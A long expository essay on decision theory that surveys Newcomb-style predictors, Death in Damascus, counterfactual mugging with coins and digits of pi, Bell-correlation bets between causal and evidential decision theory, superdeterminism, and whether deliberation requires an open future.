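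The average payoff is also the same whether or not the predictor can foresee the coin. If it can, the participant gets $1,000,000 with probability *p* and $1,000 otherwise, which gives the same formula. But an unpredictable coin makes the predictor less accurate. Neal points out that Aaronson's predictor is right only half the time when *p* is one half.

Neal also shows that a good record of predictions isn't enough to make a Newcomb problem. Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart but can't foresee how their coins will land. It predicts one box for everyone in the first group and two for everyone in the second, and is right 80% of the time in both.

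A participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the box is full. The prediction will be right if the coin selects one box and wrong if it selects both, so the act is no longer evidence about what the box contains. Once the coin has landed, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more under both EDT and CDT. Someone who would always overrule the coin for this reason doesn't belong to the first group. The theories can still differ on which group to join, since the first averages $1,000,200 and the second $800.

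### Several imperfect simulations

Neal argues that a predictor could be right 99.99% of the time only by simulating each participant's thoughts in detail. He assumes such a simulation would be conscious, in which case participants can't tell whether they are real or simulated. This changes what CDT recommends. A real participant who takes one box loses $1,000, but a simulated one causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If both possibilities are equally likely, and the simulated participant cares about the real one, taking one box is better by $499,500 on average.

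Randomising can help if the predictor runs several simulations. Suppose it runs three and follows the majority, and that the participant and all three simulations independently take one box with probability *p*. The predictor fills the box if at least two simulations take one box, so the real participant's average payoff is

`1,000,000(3p² − 2p³) + 1,000(1 − p)`

The expected payoff is highest when *p* is about 0.99983, but the gain over always taking one box is only eight cents. With $100,000 in the transparent box, the best *p* would be about 0.983 and the gain about $843. Randomising raises the expected payoff because if only one simulation takes both boxes, the other two outvote it, while a real participant who takes both gets the extra money.

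The gain depends on the coins being independent, but the real coin doesn't have to be quantum. If the simulations reproduced the real participant's coin exactly, all four would make the same choice, and the average would again be 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). The participant would then do best by always taking one box.

### Death in Damascus

Being unpredictable helps an agent much more in a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with them tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death chose the city long ago by predicting where the traveller would be, and his predictions are very accurate. The traveller will survive only if they are in the other city.

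CDT has trouble giving any advice here. As the traveller becomes more confident of going to Aleppo, Death seems more likely to be waiting there, so Damascus looks better. Leaning towards Damascus makes Aleppo look better for the same reason. EDT rates the two cities as equally bad.

In a 2014 paper called *Dicing with Death*, Arif Ahmed adds a merchant who sells coin tosses for a small fee. Heads sends the traveller to Aleppo and tails keeps them in Damascus. Death can predict whether the traveller will buy a toss but not how the coin will land. If survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and the fee is *d*, the payoffs are:

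| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the toss | −*d* | 10 − *d* | 10 − *d* | −*d* |

Suppose Death is right 99% of the time about travellers who don't buy. EDT then values each city at 0.1 and the toss at 5 − *d*, so it recommends buying at any fee below 4.9, which is almost half the value of the traveller's life.

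CDT never recommends buying. Let *a* be the traveller's probability that Death is in Aleppo. Staying in Damascus is worth 10*a* and going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − *a*). These add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, while the toss is worth 5 − *d*. Ahmed thinks buying is clearly the rational choice and concludes that CDT is false.

In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) accepts the calculation but defends CDT. A follower of CDT who keeps revising their inclinations while deliberating ends up evenly divided between the cities and certain not to buy the toss. Something then has to break the tie, and if Death can't foresee what it will be, it serves as a free coin toss and the traveller survives half the time. Lu remarks that the traveller could just as well flip a penny themselves as pay it to the merchant.

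Ahmed's argument therefore needs a Death who can foresee how the traveller breaks the tie but not how the merchant's coin lands. Wolfgang Schwarz, in an essay also called *Dicing with death*, compares the four possible combinations:

| What Death can foresee | Average result under CDT | Average result under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| Only the merchant's coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how the traveller breaks the tie | 0 | 5 − *d* |
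| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two cases, and EDT does better only in Ahmed's. Schwarz also doubts that CDT tells the traveller to remain undecided in Ahmed's case, because no choice or state of indecision is stable. An undecided traveller expects to die, so any definite choice looks better than indecision. But someone certain to buy the toss would think Death equally likely to be in either city, and could save the fee by going straight to Aleppo.

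Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd, and supports it by imagining that the traveller must give up both arms to have the coin tossed. A traveller sure of choosing the toss would notice that going straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same chance of survival with both arms intact. Schwarz suggests that decision theory may give no answer here, or may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable options. The toss is the best of these options by the measure Schwarz considers.

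Lu questions whether Death could have the powers that Ahmed needs. Statistics about the traveller's past wouldn't be enough, because the traveller has never been in this situation before. Lu argues that Death could simulate the traveller's reasoning up to the tie but couldn't predict the outcome, because whatever breaks the tie looks random to the traveller.

The argument about simulation is weak, because something can look random to the traveller without being random to Death. A robot might break ties with a pseudo-random generator whose output it hasn't worked out. If Death ran the robot's whole program, including the generator, he would get the same output. But he could still fail to predict the merchant's coin if it were a quantum device outside the robot. Ahmed needs Death to be able to predict the robot but not the coin, and that combination is coherent.

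Lu's other argument compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The player has a gadget that picks a side at random but leaves a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper reads the player's movements just before the kick. The gadget prevents this, so CDT recommends using it. In the second case, the goalkeeper decides where to dive when the player walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu says that the gadget would then leave a scar without helping, and that people want to buy the merchant's toss because they confuse Death with the first goalkeeper.

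The comparison explains why the toss is tempting, but it won't persuade a follower of EDT, because players who kick normally against the second goalkeeper score once in 100 attempts and those who use the gadget score half the time. Lu concedes that causal decision theorists "fare badly" in Ahmed's case if Death can foresee how they break ties, but blames the situation rather than the theory, as defenders of CDT do with Newcomb's problem.

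### What a predictor can foresee

People are not very good at being random. Aaronson once wrote a simple program that predicted which of two keys a person would press next, and it was right 70% to 80% of the time for most of the students who tried to beat it. A traveller who was 70% predictable would survive only 30% of the time by choosing a city on a whim. Neal considers a better method, adding up the digits of one's phone number and acting on whether the sum is even. Someone who hasn't done the sum can't predict the result, but a predictor can if it knows the number or can simulate the person adding it up.

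A pseudo-random generator with a secret key is better still. Suppose the delivery robot encrypts tomorrow's date with a 256-bit key and goes to Aleppo if the last bit of the result is 1. Even if Death knows the encryption method, he can only guess the bit unless he has the key or enough computing power to break the encryption. Trying every key would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. If Death lacks the key and his computing power is limited, the robot survives half the time, as it would with a quantum coin.

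The key doesn't help if Death has a copy of the robot's memory, because Death can use the copied key to compute the same bit. Neal notes that a predictor could exactly copy a program running on an ordinary digital computer, despite the quantum aspects of the hardware. If the program's surroundings were also artificial, the predictor could run the copy in the same surroundings on a faster machine and predict the program's choice perfectly.

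A person is harder to copy. The no-cloning theorem of quantum physics rules out duplicating an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original. Neal therefore concludes that a perfect simulation of a person is impossible. An imperfect simulation might still predict the person's choice if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does.

If Death can simulate the robot's whole program and its surroundings, the robot needs a bit that he can't obtain. It could measure a quantum system after Death has made his prediction. Nobody could foresee the result, even in a Bohmian world where it is already settled, so the robot would survive half the time in either a Bohmian or a collapse world. An ordinary coin that someone tossed yesterday and hid from Death would work equally well, as long as his simulation didn't include it.

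### Counterfactual mugging

The environment may also contain a coin that the agent doesn't control. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), an honest predictor called Omega tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin. On heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100. The agent hadn't heard of the game before the toss and will never meet Omega again.

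The case against paying is that the coin has already landed, so an agent who pays loses $100 and gets nothing in return. CDT and EDT both start from what the agent now knows and ordinarily recommend refusing.

The case for paying is that, before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates policies this way, so an agent that follows it pays. A commenter on Nesov's post supports paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but you would have refused to pay." The agent would then wish it were the kind of agent that pays.

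Another commenter replies that some other predictor might reward agents for refusing. If "No-mega" gave $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega, paying would be the better policy only when fewer than about 33% of the predictors the agent might meet were like it. This matters when choosing a policy in advance, but it isn't a strong objection to paying in Nesov's example, since the example gives no reason to think No-mega is as likely as Omega.

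If the coin is quantum and the many-worlds interpretation is true, the other outcome also happens. An agent that pays loses $100 in one branch, but its counterpart in another gets $10,000. In a postscript to *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov excludes this reason for paying by asking readers to assume that the coin gives the same result in almost all branches, so that almost nobody gets the $10,000.

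According to *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), an agent that cares about the other branch can have a reason to pay even if it doesn't accept UDT. For a follower of EDT, paying is evidence that Omega predicted payment in the other branch too. This reason doesn't apply to an orthodox follower of CDT, because paying in one branch doesn't cause anything in the other.

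Someone who pays only for the counterpart's sake should therefore refuse if a collapse theory is true, since heads was possible but never happened, while someone who pays because it is the best policy has the same reason to pay either way. A commenter on *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* models the game as two programs, one for each result of the coin, and stipulates that the agent cares about both equally. In this model the agent pays whether or not the second program describes a real branch.

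### When the coin is a digit of pi

Now suppose Omega uses the 10,000th decimal of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid if the digit had been even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may think that odd and even are equally likely, so a policy of paying still seems to have an expected value of $4,950. But the digit is 8, and it was mathematically impossible for it to be odd.

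| What Omega uses | Could the result have been different? | Does anyone get $10,000 if the agent pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum coin, many-worlds | Both results happen | Yes, the agent's counterpart in the other branch |
| Quantum coin, collapse theory | Yes | No |
| Quantum coin, Bohm's theory | Not with the same past and laws | No |
| Digit of pi | No | No |

The forum post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument for paying anyway. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will play this game for it, and the AI keeps the winnings. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program can. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay when Omega asks, which amounts to deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that gives each result a probability of one half should accept, so it should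 write a program that pays even after proving that the digit is even. If the AI wants to make the same choices as the program it would write, it should pay too.

The post expresses unease about this conclusion. To an agent that has calculated the digit, "the digit is even" may look as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. Paying then seems to require the agent to care about copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. *Disentangling four motivations* calls it nonsensical to care about impossible worlds for their own sake, but notes that there might be real worlds where Omega offers the opposite bet, asking for money if the digit is odd. An agent that pays in this world might benefit its counterparts in those. This reason to pay depends on such worlds existing, which the game doesn't guarantee.

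The argument about writing a program is convincing for a designer who doesn't know the digit, but less so for an agent that already knows it. *Disentangling four motivations* treats an earlier commitment as a separate reason to pay. An agent that doesn't know the digit can benefit from committing to pay, because that can affect what Omega predicts. An agent that never had a chance to commit, or that knew the digit from the start, doesn't have this reason. The commitment argument therefore doesn't lead to bets on whether 2 + 2 = 5, because no designer would have been unsure about that.

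The timing of the commitment also matters. If Omega made its prediction before the agent committed, a commitment based on CDT wouldn't cover this case, because the commitment can't have affected the prediction. One based on EDT could still lead the agent to pay.

*Disentangling four motivations* also considers a reason to pay like the one in Neal's analysis. When the coin lands heads, Omega may simulate the agent seeing tails to find out whether it would pay. An agent that sees tails could therefore be the simulation, in which case paying would cause Omega to give the real agent $10,000. If the agent is equally likely to be real or simulated, and cares about the real agent in both cases, paying is worth $4,950 even under CDT. But Omega would then be lying to the simulation about the coin, which contradicts the assumption that it is honest.

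### What would the agent have done?

Omega's own task is harder with a digit of pi than with a coin. To find out what the agent would do on tails, Omega can run the agent's program with "tails" as its input. It could do the same with "the digit is even", as long as the program accepts this without checking. But suppose Omega uses the 10,001st decimal of pi, which is 5, and the agent always checks. Omega then needs a logical counterfactual, even if the agent doesn't, because before paying out it has to determine what the agent would have done if the digit had been even and the agent had correctly verified this. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* identifies this as a difficulty for one attempt to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

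A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that Omega compare the lengths of two proofs, one that the agent pays if the digit is even and one that the agent refuses if the digit is even. When the digit is odd, both statements are true as material conditionals, so Omega uses the one with the shorter proof. A reply points out that there might be a very short proof that the digit is odd. Both statements would then have short proofs too, and the agent might not get the $10,000 because of a fact about pi that has nothing to do with its willingness to pay. The method seems to work only if the digit is harder to calculate than the agent's decision.

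### Who picked the digit?

Omega might also have chosen the 10,000th digit because it already knew that the digit was even. An agent with a policy of paying would then lose $100 every time. One commenter on the same post says that this is the important difference between the two kinds of coin. Omega's wishes can't influence the result of a quantum coin toss, but they may influence which digit it chooses.

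Another participant objects that quantum physics has nothing to do with decision theory, since even in a deterministic universe, agents with limited computing power would see things that look random. The first replies that a quantum toss is just a simple way to guarantee that Omega has no influence, and that cryptography might provide an equivalent guarantee in a deterministic world. For example, Omega and the agent could each seal a large number in an envelope, then open both and use the digit of pi at the position given by the sum. If the agent chose its number unpredictably, Omega couldn't steer the game towards an even digit.

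Without such a guarantee, the agent has to judge how likely it is that Omega cheated. Because the prize is much larger than the payment, a policy of paying is still worthwhile if the agent beforehand gave an odd digit more than a 1 in 101 chance. Suppose the agent is 97% confident that Omega always picks an even digit, and gives the remaining 3% to a fair choice. The probability of an odd digit is then 1.5%, and the policy is worth 0.015 × $10,000 − 0.985 × $100 = $51.50 on average. At 99% confidence, the probability falls to 0.5%, and the policy loses $49.50 on average.

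## Do quantum correlations favour one decision theory?

In most of these games, a hidden coin tossed yesterday works as well as a quantum one. But it doesn't work as well as entangled particles, which quantum theory describes by a single shared state even when they are far apart. Measurements on these particles are correlated in a way that is hard to explain if the results were fixed in advance. Several philosophers have used these correlations to design bets that causal decision theory (CDT) seems to get wrong.

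Suppose a source sends one particle to device A and another to device B, which are too far apart to signal to each other in time. Each device has a switch with settings 1, 2 and 3, and shows "yes" or "no" after measuring its particle. The physicist David Mermin described this arrangement in 1981. Over many runs, it behaves as follows:

- At the same setting, the devices always give the same answer.
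- At different settings, they give the same answer one time in four.
- Each device on its own says "yes" half the time, whatever the settings are.

When the devices are set differently, quantum mechanics predicts that they agree one time in four for spin measurements in directions 120 degrees apart, and experiments on entangled particles confirm its predictions. The obvious explanation for agreement at the same setting, that the particles carry a list of answers, predicts a higher rate if the settings vary at random, independently of the lists. Both particles must carry the same list, such as "yes, yes, no" for settings 1, 2 and 3, or they would sometimes disagree at the same setting. With three settings and only two possible answers, at least two settings on every list share an answer. So at least one of the three ways to pick two different settings produces agreement, and the devices should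 agree at least one time in three when set differently.

Letting the particles carry chances instead of fixed answers doesn't help. Suppose that at setting 1, A gives "yes" with chance *x* and B with chance *y*, and neither result affects the other. They agree with probability *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). This has to equal 1, so *x* and *y* must both be 0 or both be 1, which means the particles carry fixed answers.

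This is a simple version of the theorem John Bell proved in 1964. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) discusses its three main assumptions. The first is that, given the particles' hidden state, a result doesn't depend on the distant setting. The second is that, given that state, it doesn't depend on the distant result either. Together these two make up locality. The third is that the settings are independent of the hidden state. Bohm's deterministic theory gives up the first and collapse theories give up the second, so both can predict one in four.

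### Cavalcanti's game

Cavalcanti (2009) points out in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* that CDT's formula has the same form as the explanations that Bell ruled out. If CDT's hypotheses about causes describe the particles' hidden state, keeping their probabilities the same for every act amounts to assuming that the measurement settings are independent of that state, and letting an act change only what it can influence amounts to assuming locality.

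In Cavalcanti's illustration, Alice and Charlie are in different cities, each with a long row of boxes. On each box they press a red or a green button, and a marble comes out marked +1 or −1. A host calculates a number *F* from the marks. If the marks are fixed in advance and independent of the buttons, *F* averages at most 2, but entangled particles can raise that average to 2√2, or about 2.83. Alice can take $1,000 or play for $1,000,000, which she wins if *F* is above 2.8. The host explains that the boxes had correctly predicted which buttons people would press. Alice follows CDT, so she reasons that she can't change the marks already on the marbles and takes the $1,000. Almost everyone who plays wins the million.

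With real particles, CDT's advice depends on what explains the correlations. If the cause is a faster-than-light influence or backwards causation, CDT uses the quantum probabilities. If something in the past is linked to both the particles and the choice of buttons, CDT expects at most 2. Cavalcanti thinks the same is true if the correlations have no cause at all. These accounts predict the same observations, so no evidence can change Alice's confidence in them. If she gives credence ε to the accounts that limit *F* to 2, her expected value for *F* is at most

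`2ε + 2√2(1 − ε)`

This is below 2√2 for any ε above zero. Cavalcanti concludes that the host can always choose a winning threshold at which Alice wrongly refuses to play.

That last step doesn't follow. The same account is true of all the boxes, and Alice is unsure which one it is, so if ε is 1%, she should be about 99% confident of winning and value the game at about $990,000. A different prize would repair the argument. Suppose a ticket costs $2,825 and pays $1,000 times *F*. Alice values it at no more than $2,820, although it pays about $2,828 on average, so she refuses it and forgoes an average profit of only about $3.

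Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, find that Cavalcanti also mistakenly treats Charlie's choices as Alice's acts. To Alice, Charlie's choices are facts about the world, and CDT allows her to treat them as evidence about the hidden state.

### Ahmed and Caulton's bets

In Ahmed and Caulton's version, a single agent picks two different settings and bets on whether the answers will be the same or different. A winning bet pays $2 on "same" and $1 on "different". Under the quantum probabilities, betting on "same" has an expected value of 0.25 × $2 = $0.50, and betting on "different" has an expected value of 0.75 × $1 = $0.75.

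They argue that CDT can still recommend "same". If nothing at one device causes anything at the other, they say, CDT must multiply the separate chances of the two answers. As shown above, perfect agreement at equal settings then forces these chances to be 0 or 1, so the agent must reason as if the particles carried lists.

Let *M* be its highest probability of agreement for any two different settings, and *m* its lowest. Every list produces agreement for at least one of the three combinations, so the three probabilities add up to at least 1. Their sum is at most *m* + 2*M*, so 2*M* is at least 1 − *m*. The best bet on "same" is worth 2*M* and the best bet on "different" is worth 1 − *m*, so an agent that follows CDT never prefers the best "different" bet to the best "same" bet. An agent that bets on "same" earns 25 cents less per run than one that follows evidential decision theory (EDT).

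Ahmed and Caulton consider eight hypotheses about the correlations and find this conflict in three. In each, two things are correlated without any causal link between them: the settings and the particles' earlier state, the two results, or a result and the distant setting. They also adjust the bets so that the conflict arises for an agent that gives any of these hypotheses a credence above zero. They concede that no version of the many-worlds interpretation produces the conflict.

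### May CDT use a correlation that isn't causal?

Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, deny that these are Newcomb problems. In their view, the agent's choice neither influences the results nor provides evidence about them, so CDT and EDT recommend the same choice. Harper, who helped to found CDT, and his co-authors say that "causal" was always a stand-in for dependencies in nature. Under CDT, an agent should match its expectations to the chances. We can learn the chances from experiments, even if nobody can find a causal explanation for them.

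They also accuse Ahmed and Caulton of contradicting their own hypotheses. If the two results are correlated by law, with no cause behind the correlation, then multiplying their separate chances is a mistake, because it assumes that they aren't correlated. An EDT agent that accepted this assumption would also bet against the evidence.

Schwarz makes the same objection in *Betting on collapse*, with an example. Both switches are on 3 and the run is over, but the agent hasn't seen the answers. For $0.90, it can buy a bet that pays $1 if the answers match. They must already match, and the fact that buying the bet doesn't influence them is no reason to put the chance of a match at one half. On the forum page *Another problem with CDT, involving Bell's Theorem*, a commenter similarly argues that a follower of CDT who believes the particles share one wavefunction can win Cavalcanti's game.

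Ahmed and Caulton anticipated part of this reply. They say CDT depends on the chances in a single run, which may vary between runs and need not match long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that if the chances in every run obey Bell's limit, so does their average. The observed frequencies could then exceed the limit only if the runs at each setting were an unrepresentative sample of all the runs.

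This reply succeeds for collapse theories, because they contradict the disputed step from "no causal link" to "no correlation once the hidden state is given". But the reply does not rule out that the sample really is unfair.

### Settings that aren't independent

Suppose that when the settings are going to be 1 and 2, the particles carry a list with different answers for 1 and 2 in three runs out of four, and similarly for the other combinations. The devices then agree in one run out of four, although every answer is fixed in advance and neither device influences the other. Superdeterminism escapes Bell's theorem in this way, by keeping locality and denying that the settings are independent of the hidden state.

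*From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (Waegell and McQueen, 2025) compares statistical independence to representative sampling. In 1936, *Literary Digest* polled 2.4 million voters and wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose. Its sample included too many wealthy voters. A pollster can correct this mistake, but if superdeterminism is true, no way of choosing the measurement settings gives a representative sample of the particles. Physicists have tried choosing the settings with pseudo-random generators, quantum devices and light from distant quasars.

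Bell thought a pseudo-random generator should be good enough to choose the measurement settings. Its output might depend on whether the millionth digit of some number is odd or even, and that digit is unlikely to matter for anything else. The settings don't have to be undetermined, as long as they are independent of the particles.

Physicists including Gerard 't Hooft, Sabine Hossenfelder and Tim Palmer have tried to develop superdeterministic theories. In Hossenfelder's models, the hidden state depends on the setting the experimenter will choose, and specifies no result for any other setting. Critics reply that the same argument could explain away the results of any drug trial, since the patients who got the drug might have been the ones who were going to recover anyway. Waegell and McQueen agree that superdeterminism is conspiratorial, but call it "pre-scientific" rather than unscientific.

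The name is misleading, because determinism alone doesn't make the settings depend on the particles. In Bohm's theory, as usually understood, the two are independent. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) notes that one can also give up independence without determinism. Waegell and McQueen imagine goblins with free will who tamper with the particles or the experimenter's brain so that nobody ever makes a revealing measurement. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for deterministic theories, and distinguishes it from backwards causation, which also breaks independence.

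If superdeterminism is true, Ahmed and Caulton's bet is a Newcomb problem. Choosing settings 1 and 2 is evidence that the list has different answers for them, but the choice doesn't affect the list. An agent who follows CDT ignores this evidence and may bet on "same". Koberinski and colleagues object that a theorem by Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker rules out answers that are fixed regardless of what else is measured. But that theorem needs more measurements than the three in this game, and such lists are easy to write down for these three.

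Even here, CDT goes wrong only if the agent chooses the settings and the bet together. If the agent sets the switches before betting, or somebody else sets them, it can update on the settings, so it gives "different" a probability of 75% and bets correctly. The dispute therefore depends on whether an agent should treat its own choice of settings as evidence about something it can't influence, and people who disagree about Newcomb's problem will disagree here too.

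Logical decision theory's recommendation would depend on how the correlation arose. If a goblin prepared the list by running the agent's program, the list would depend on the program's output, and the agent should bet on "different". If the correlation came from a coincidence at the start of the universe, there might be no such dependence, in which case the agent would reason as CDT does.

Newcomb's predictor could show the participant its prediction. Cavalcanti argues that the hidden state, by contrast, must stay unknown to agents, because they could otherwise use the correlations to send signals faster than light. A contrary agent therefore cannot learn the hidden state and then choose settings that defeat it.

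### When another setting would break the laws

Palmer (2023), in *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy*, gives up independence without appealing to hidden manipulation or coincidence. In his model, each pair of particles has a unique hidden state. Experimenters control the direction of a measurement only approximately. The exact direction also depends on the hidden state, which includes everything else that could affect that direction, even events in the Andromeda galaxy. The laws allow two exact directions together only if the cosine of the angle between them is rational (a ratio of whole numbers). A similar rule applies to the angles of the triangle that three directions form on a sphere.

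Palmer proves that if direction X is compatible with both Y and Z under these rules, then, except in special cases, Y and Z are incompatible. Bell's original argument, like the counting of lists above, compares three combinations of settings for the same particles. In Palmer's theory, at least one of these combinations would break the laws, so it has no result to count.

The counting argument relies on results of measurements that nobody made, since each device uses only one setting per run. Theories differ on whether such results exist. In Bohm's theory, an unperformed measurement would have had a definite result, though this may depend on the distant setting. In a collapse theory, it would have had only a chance of each result. In Palmer's theory, some unperformed measurements have neither a result nor a chance of one. Waegell and McQueen argue that a theory of this kind need not violate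 independence.

Palmer's experimenter resembles the delivery robot at the fork because, in both cases, changing one small thing while keeping the rest fixed leads to something impossible. *Discretised Hilbert Space and Superdeterminism* (2022) warns that an apparently minimal change to one event may be a maximal change by the theory's own measure of distance. The robot's supposition looks just as minimal, since it changes only one output.

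Palmer's claim is stronger than determinism. In an ordinary deterministic theory, one can suppose that the past differed only in Bell's millionth digit and work out what would have followed. In Palmer's theory, even that slightly different past may violate the theory's laws.

The two cases differ in what would make the alternative possible. Palmer's experimenter could have chosen another setting if the hidden state had also been slightly different. Palmer shows that the restrictions disappear when one describes the world with any limited precision, so everyday counterfactuals still work. But no change to the robot's surroundings would make its program return "right" if it ran correctly.

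The experimenter and the robot also differ in what they can know. Nobody can tell in advance which settings Palmer's laws exclude, so an experimenter can't use those laws to prove that she won't choose a certain setting. The robot can read its own program, which makes spurious proofs possible. Palmer's theory therefore doesn't create a five-and-ten problem, and rejecting the theory wouldn't solve one.

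### Chance or locality?

The table shows what CDT recommends when the agent chooses the settings and the bet together.

| Explanation of the correlations | Deterministic? | How the setting is related to the rest | CDT's bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohm's theory | Yes | It influences the distant result | "Different" |
| Collapse theory | No | The results are correlated by law | "Different", if CDT may use such correlations |
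| Backwards causation | Either | It influences the earlier hidden state | "Different" |
| Superdeterminism with lists | Usually | It is only evidence about the hidden state | May be "same" |

CDT can bet correctly whether or not the laws are deterministic, so these bets mainly test what an agent believes about locality and causation. They favour EDT only for someone who takes superdeterminism seriously and already thinks Newcomb's problem favours EDT.

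Indeterminism matters at one point, because only chancy laws can leave two distant results correlated even given everything earlier. If the laws are deterministic, the complete earlier state and the settings fix both results, which leaves no correlation to explain. Defenders of CDT who believe in a collapse theory have to say whether CDT should take these remaining correlations into account, and Koberinski and colleagues give them good reason to say it should.

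## Does choosing require an open future, and could quantum physics supply one?

Chancy laws make little difference to bets on entangled particles, but many people think choice itself would be impossible without them.

In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), the philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that anyone who deliberates between two acts must believe that both are possible. He imagined someone in a room with two doors who believes that one is locked but doesn't know which. This person can wonder which door will open, or decide which handle to try first, but can't deliberate about which door to leave by. If determinism is true, every choice is like this, because only one of the acts is possible and the agent doesn't yet know which. Van Inwagen concluded that determinists who deliberate have contradictory beliefs.

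Tomis Kapitan, Dana Nelkin and Derk Pereboom think that a deliberator needs something weaker. Kapitan requires only that each act be compatible with what the agent takes to be settled. Nelkin adds that the agent must expect its deliberation to explain which act it performs. For Pereboom, the agent must not be certain which act it will perform, or see a conflict between either act and what it regards as settled. It must also believe that if it judged one of the acts best, it would normally perform that act as a result.

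The person in the room fails Pereboom's second condition, because deciding on the locked door wouldn't get them through it. A determinist who faces two unlocked doors can meet both conditions. Pereboom's conditions explain the example at least as well as van Inwagen's account does, and they don't require people to reject determinism in order to deliberate.

Suppose the delivery robot is sure that physics is deterministic, and has its program in memory but hasn't worked out what the program returns. Van Inwagen would say it can't consistently deliberate. Pereboom's conditions allow it to, since it doesn't know what the program will return and its decisions control its wheels. Now suppose the robot knows that it will go left unless a particular atom decays. It can correctly believe that both roads are possible, but it has nothing to deliberate about, because its judgement makes no difference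 to which road it takes. So believing in an open future isn't enough for deliberation, and the first case suggests that it isn't necessary either.

An agent can meet both of Pereboom's conditions and still take the five in the five-and-ten problem. The proof-searching agent meets the first because it doesn't know which bill it will take until its search ends, and the second because it would take whichever bill its program selected. The second condition concerns the link between the agent's judgement and its act, but the agent's error is about the act's consequences.

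### Can an agent predict its own choice while making it?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) divides by the probability of an act, so an agent using it needs probabilities for its own acts while it is still deciding. The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that an agent can have them, and his slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction.

One argument for this uses bets. Suppose the left-hand road is worth 10 to the robot and the right-hand road is worth 9. Someone offers it a ticket that pays 5 if it goes right. The robot would pay up to 4 for the ticket, because it could then go right and get 9 + 5 − 4 = 10, as much as it would get by going left without the ticket. Paying up to 4 for a ticket like this would normally indicate that the buyer thinks the payout is 80% likely, but the robot was going to go left until it heard about the ticket. The price it would pay depends on how the ticket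 changes its plans, so we can't use that price to measure how likely it thinks it is to go right.

Alan Hájek replied in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that this is a problem with using bets to measure beliefs, and doesn't show that the beliefs are missing. He seems right. An onlooker can think that the robot will probably go left, and it would be strange if the robot had to give up the same opinion as soon as it started to deliberate.

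Another of Levi's arguments resembles the five-and-ten problem. Suppose an agent is certain that it will choose rationally and has worked out which act is best. It is then certain that it won't perform any other act. Levi held that if an agent is certain it won't perform an act, that act isn't an option for it. The best act is therefore the only option left, and the agent has nothing to compare it with. Levi's remedy was that agents shouldn't predict their own choices while deliberating. The alternatives would then remain options, but the agent would still need a way to find out what they lead to.

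James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory (CDT), allows agents to have these probabilities and to override them. An agent that regards itself as free doesn't have to base its beliefs about its acts on earlier evidence, since its decision will provide better evidence. A robot that has gone left on 99 of the last 100 days can decide to go right, and then be confident that it will. But it couldn't override a valid proof of what its program returns. The chicken rule comes closest to such an override, because it keeps the agent from ever finding such a proof.

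### Open to the agent, closed to physics

Christian List argues in *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019) that an agent can have real alternatives even if physics is deterministic. Describing someone as an agent leaves out most of the physical detail. Suppose two arrangements of atoms both count as "a customer deciding between tea and coffee", and the laws of physics lead from the first to tea and from the second to coffee. Each arrangement has only one possible future, but the customer's state of mind is compatible with both drinks.

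List argues that what a person can do is a question for psychology, and that our best theories of human behaviour treat people as having several options. A critic will say that the customer's atoms are in one arrangement or the other, so only one drink is really possible. List replies that this mixes the physical and psychological levels of description.

List's proposal works less well for the delivery robot. A description of the robot as an agent would include its program and what it has observed, and in every arrangement of atoms that fits this description, the robot goes left unless its hardware fails. The description "a robot at a fork" is compatible with taking either road, but only because it also fits robots with other programs.

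Even the customer needs to know more than that both drinks are possible. Most of the arrangements that lead to coffee might also include a headache that the coffee doesn't cause. A customer who judged coffee by what happens in those arrangements would blame it for the headache, just as the agent that habitually takes the $5 blames the $10 bill for the cosmic ray.

### Treating a choice as if it had no cause

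Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency* starts from how people ordinarily judge options. Jack can go to town by bus for £2 or by limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody would recommend it to him for that reason. We consider what would follow from hiring it and ignore what would have led him to do so. We treat his choice as if it entered the world from outside, although we know it has causes.

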